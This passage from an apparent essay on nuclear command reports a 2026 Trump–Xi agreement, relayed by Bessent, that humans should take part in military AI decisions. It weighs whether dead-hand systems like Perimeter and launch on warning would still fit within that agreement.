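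The result most relevant to nuclear retaliation came out the next day, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Taken literally, the agreement would rule out a fully automatic dead hand, but a system like Perimeter could comply because officers launch the rockets. The agreement would also allow launch on warning, in which a leader with ten minutes to decide might do little more than approve what the computer recommends.
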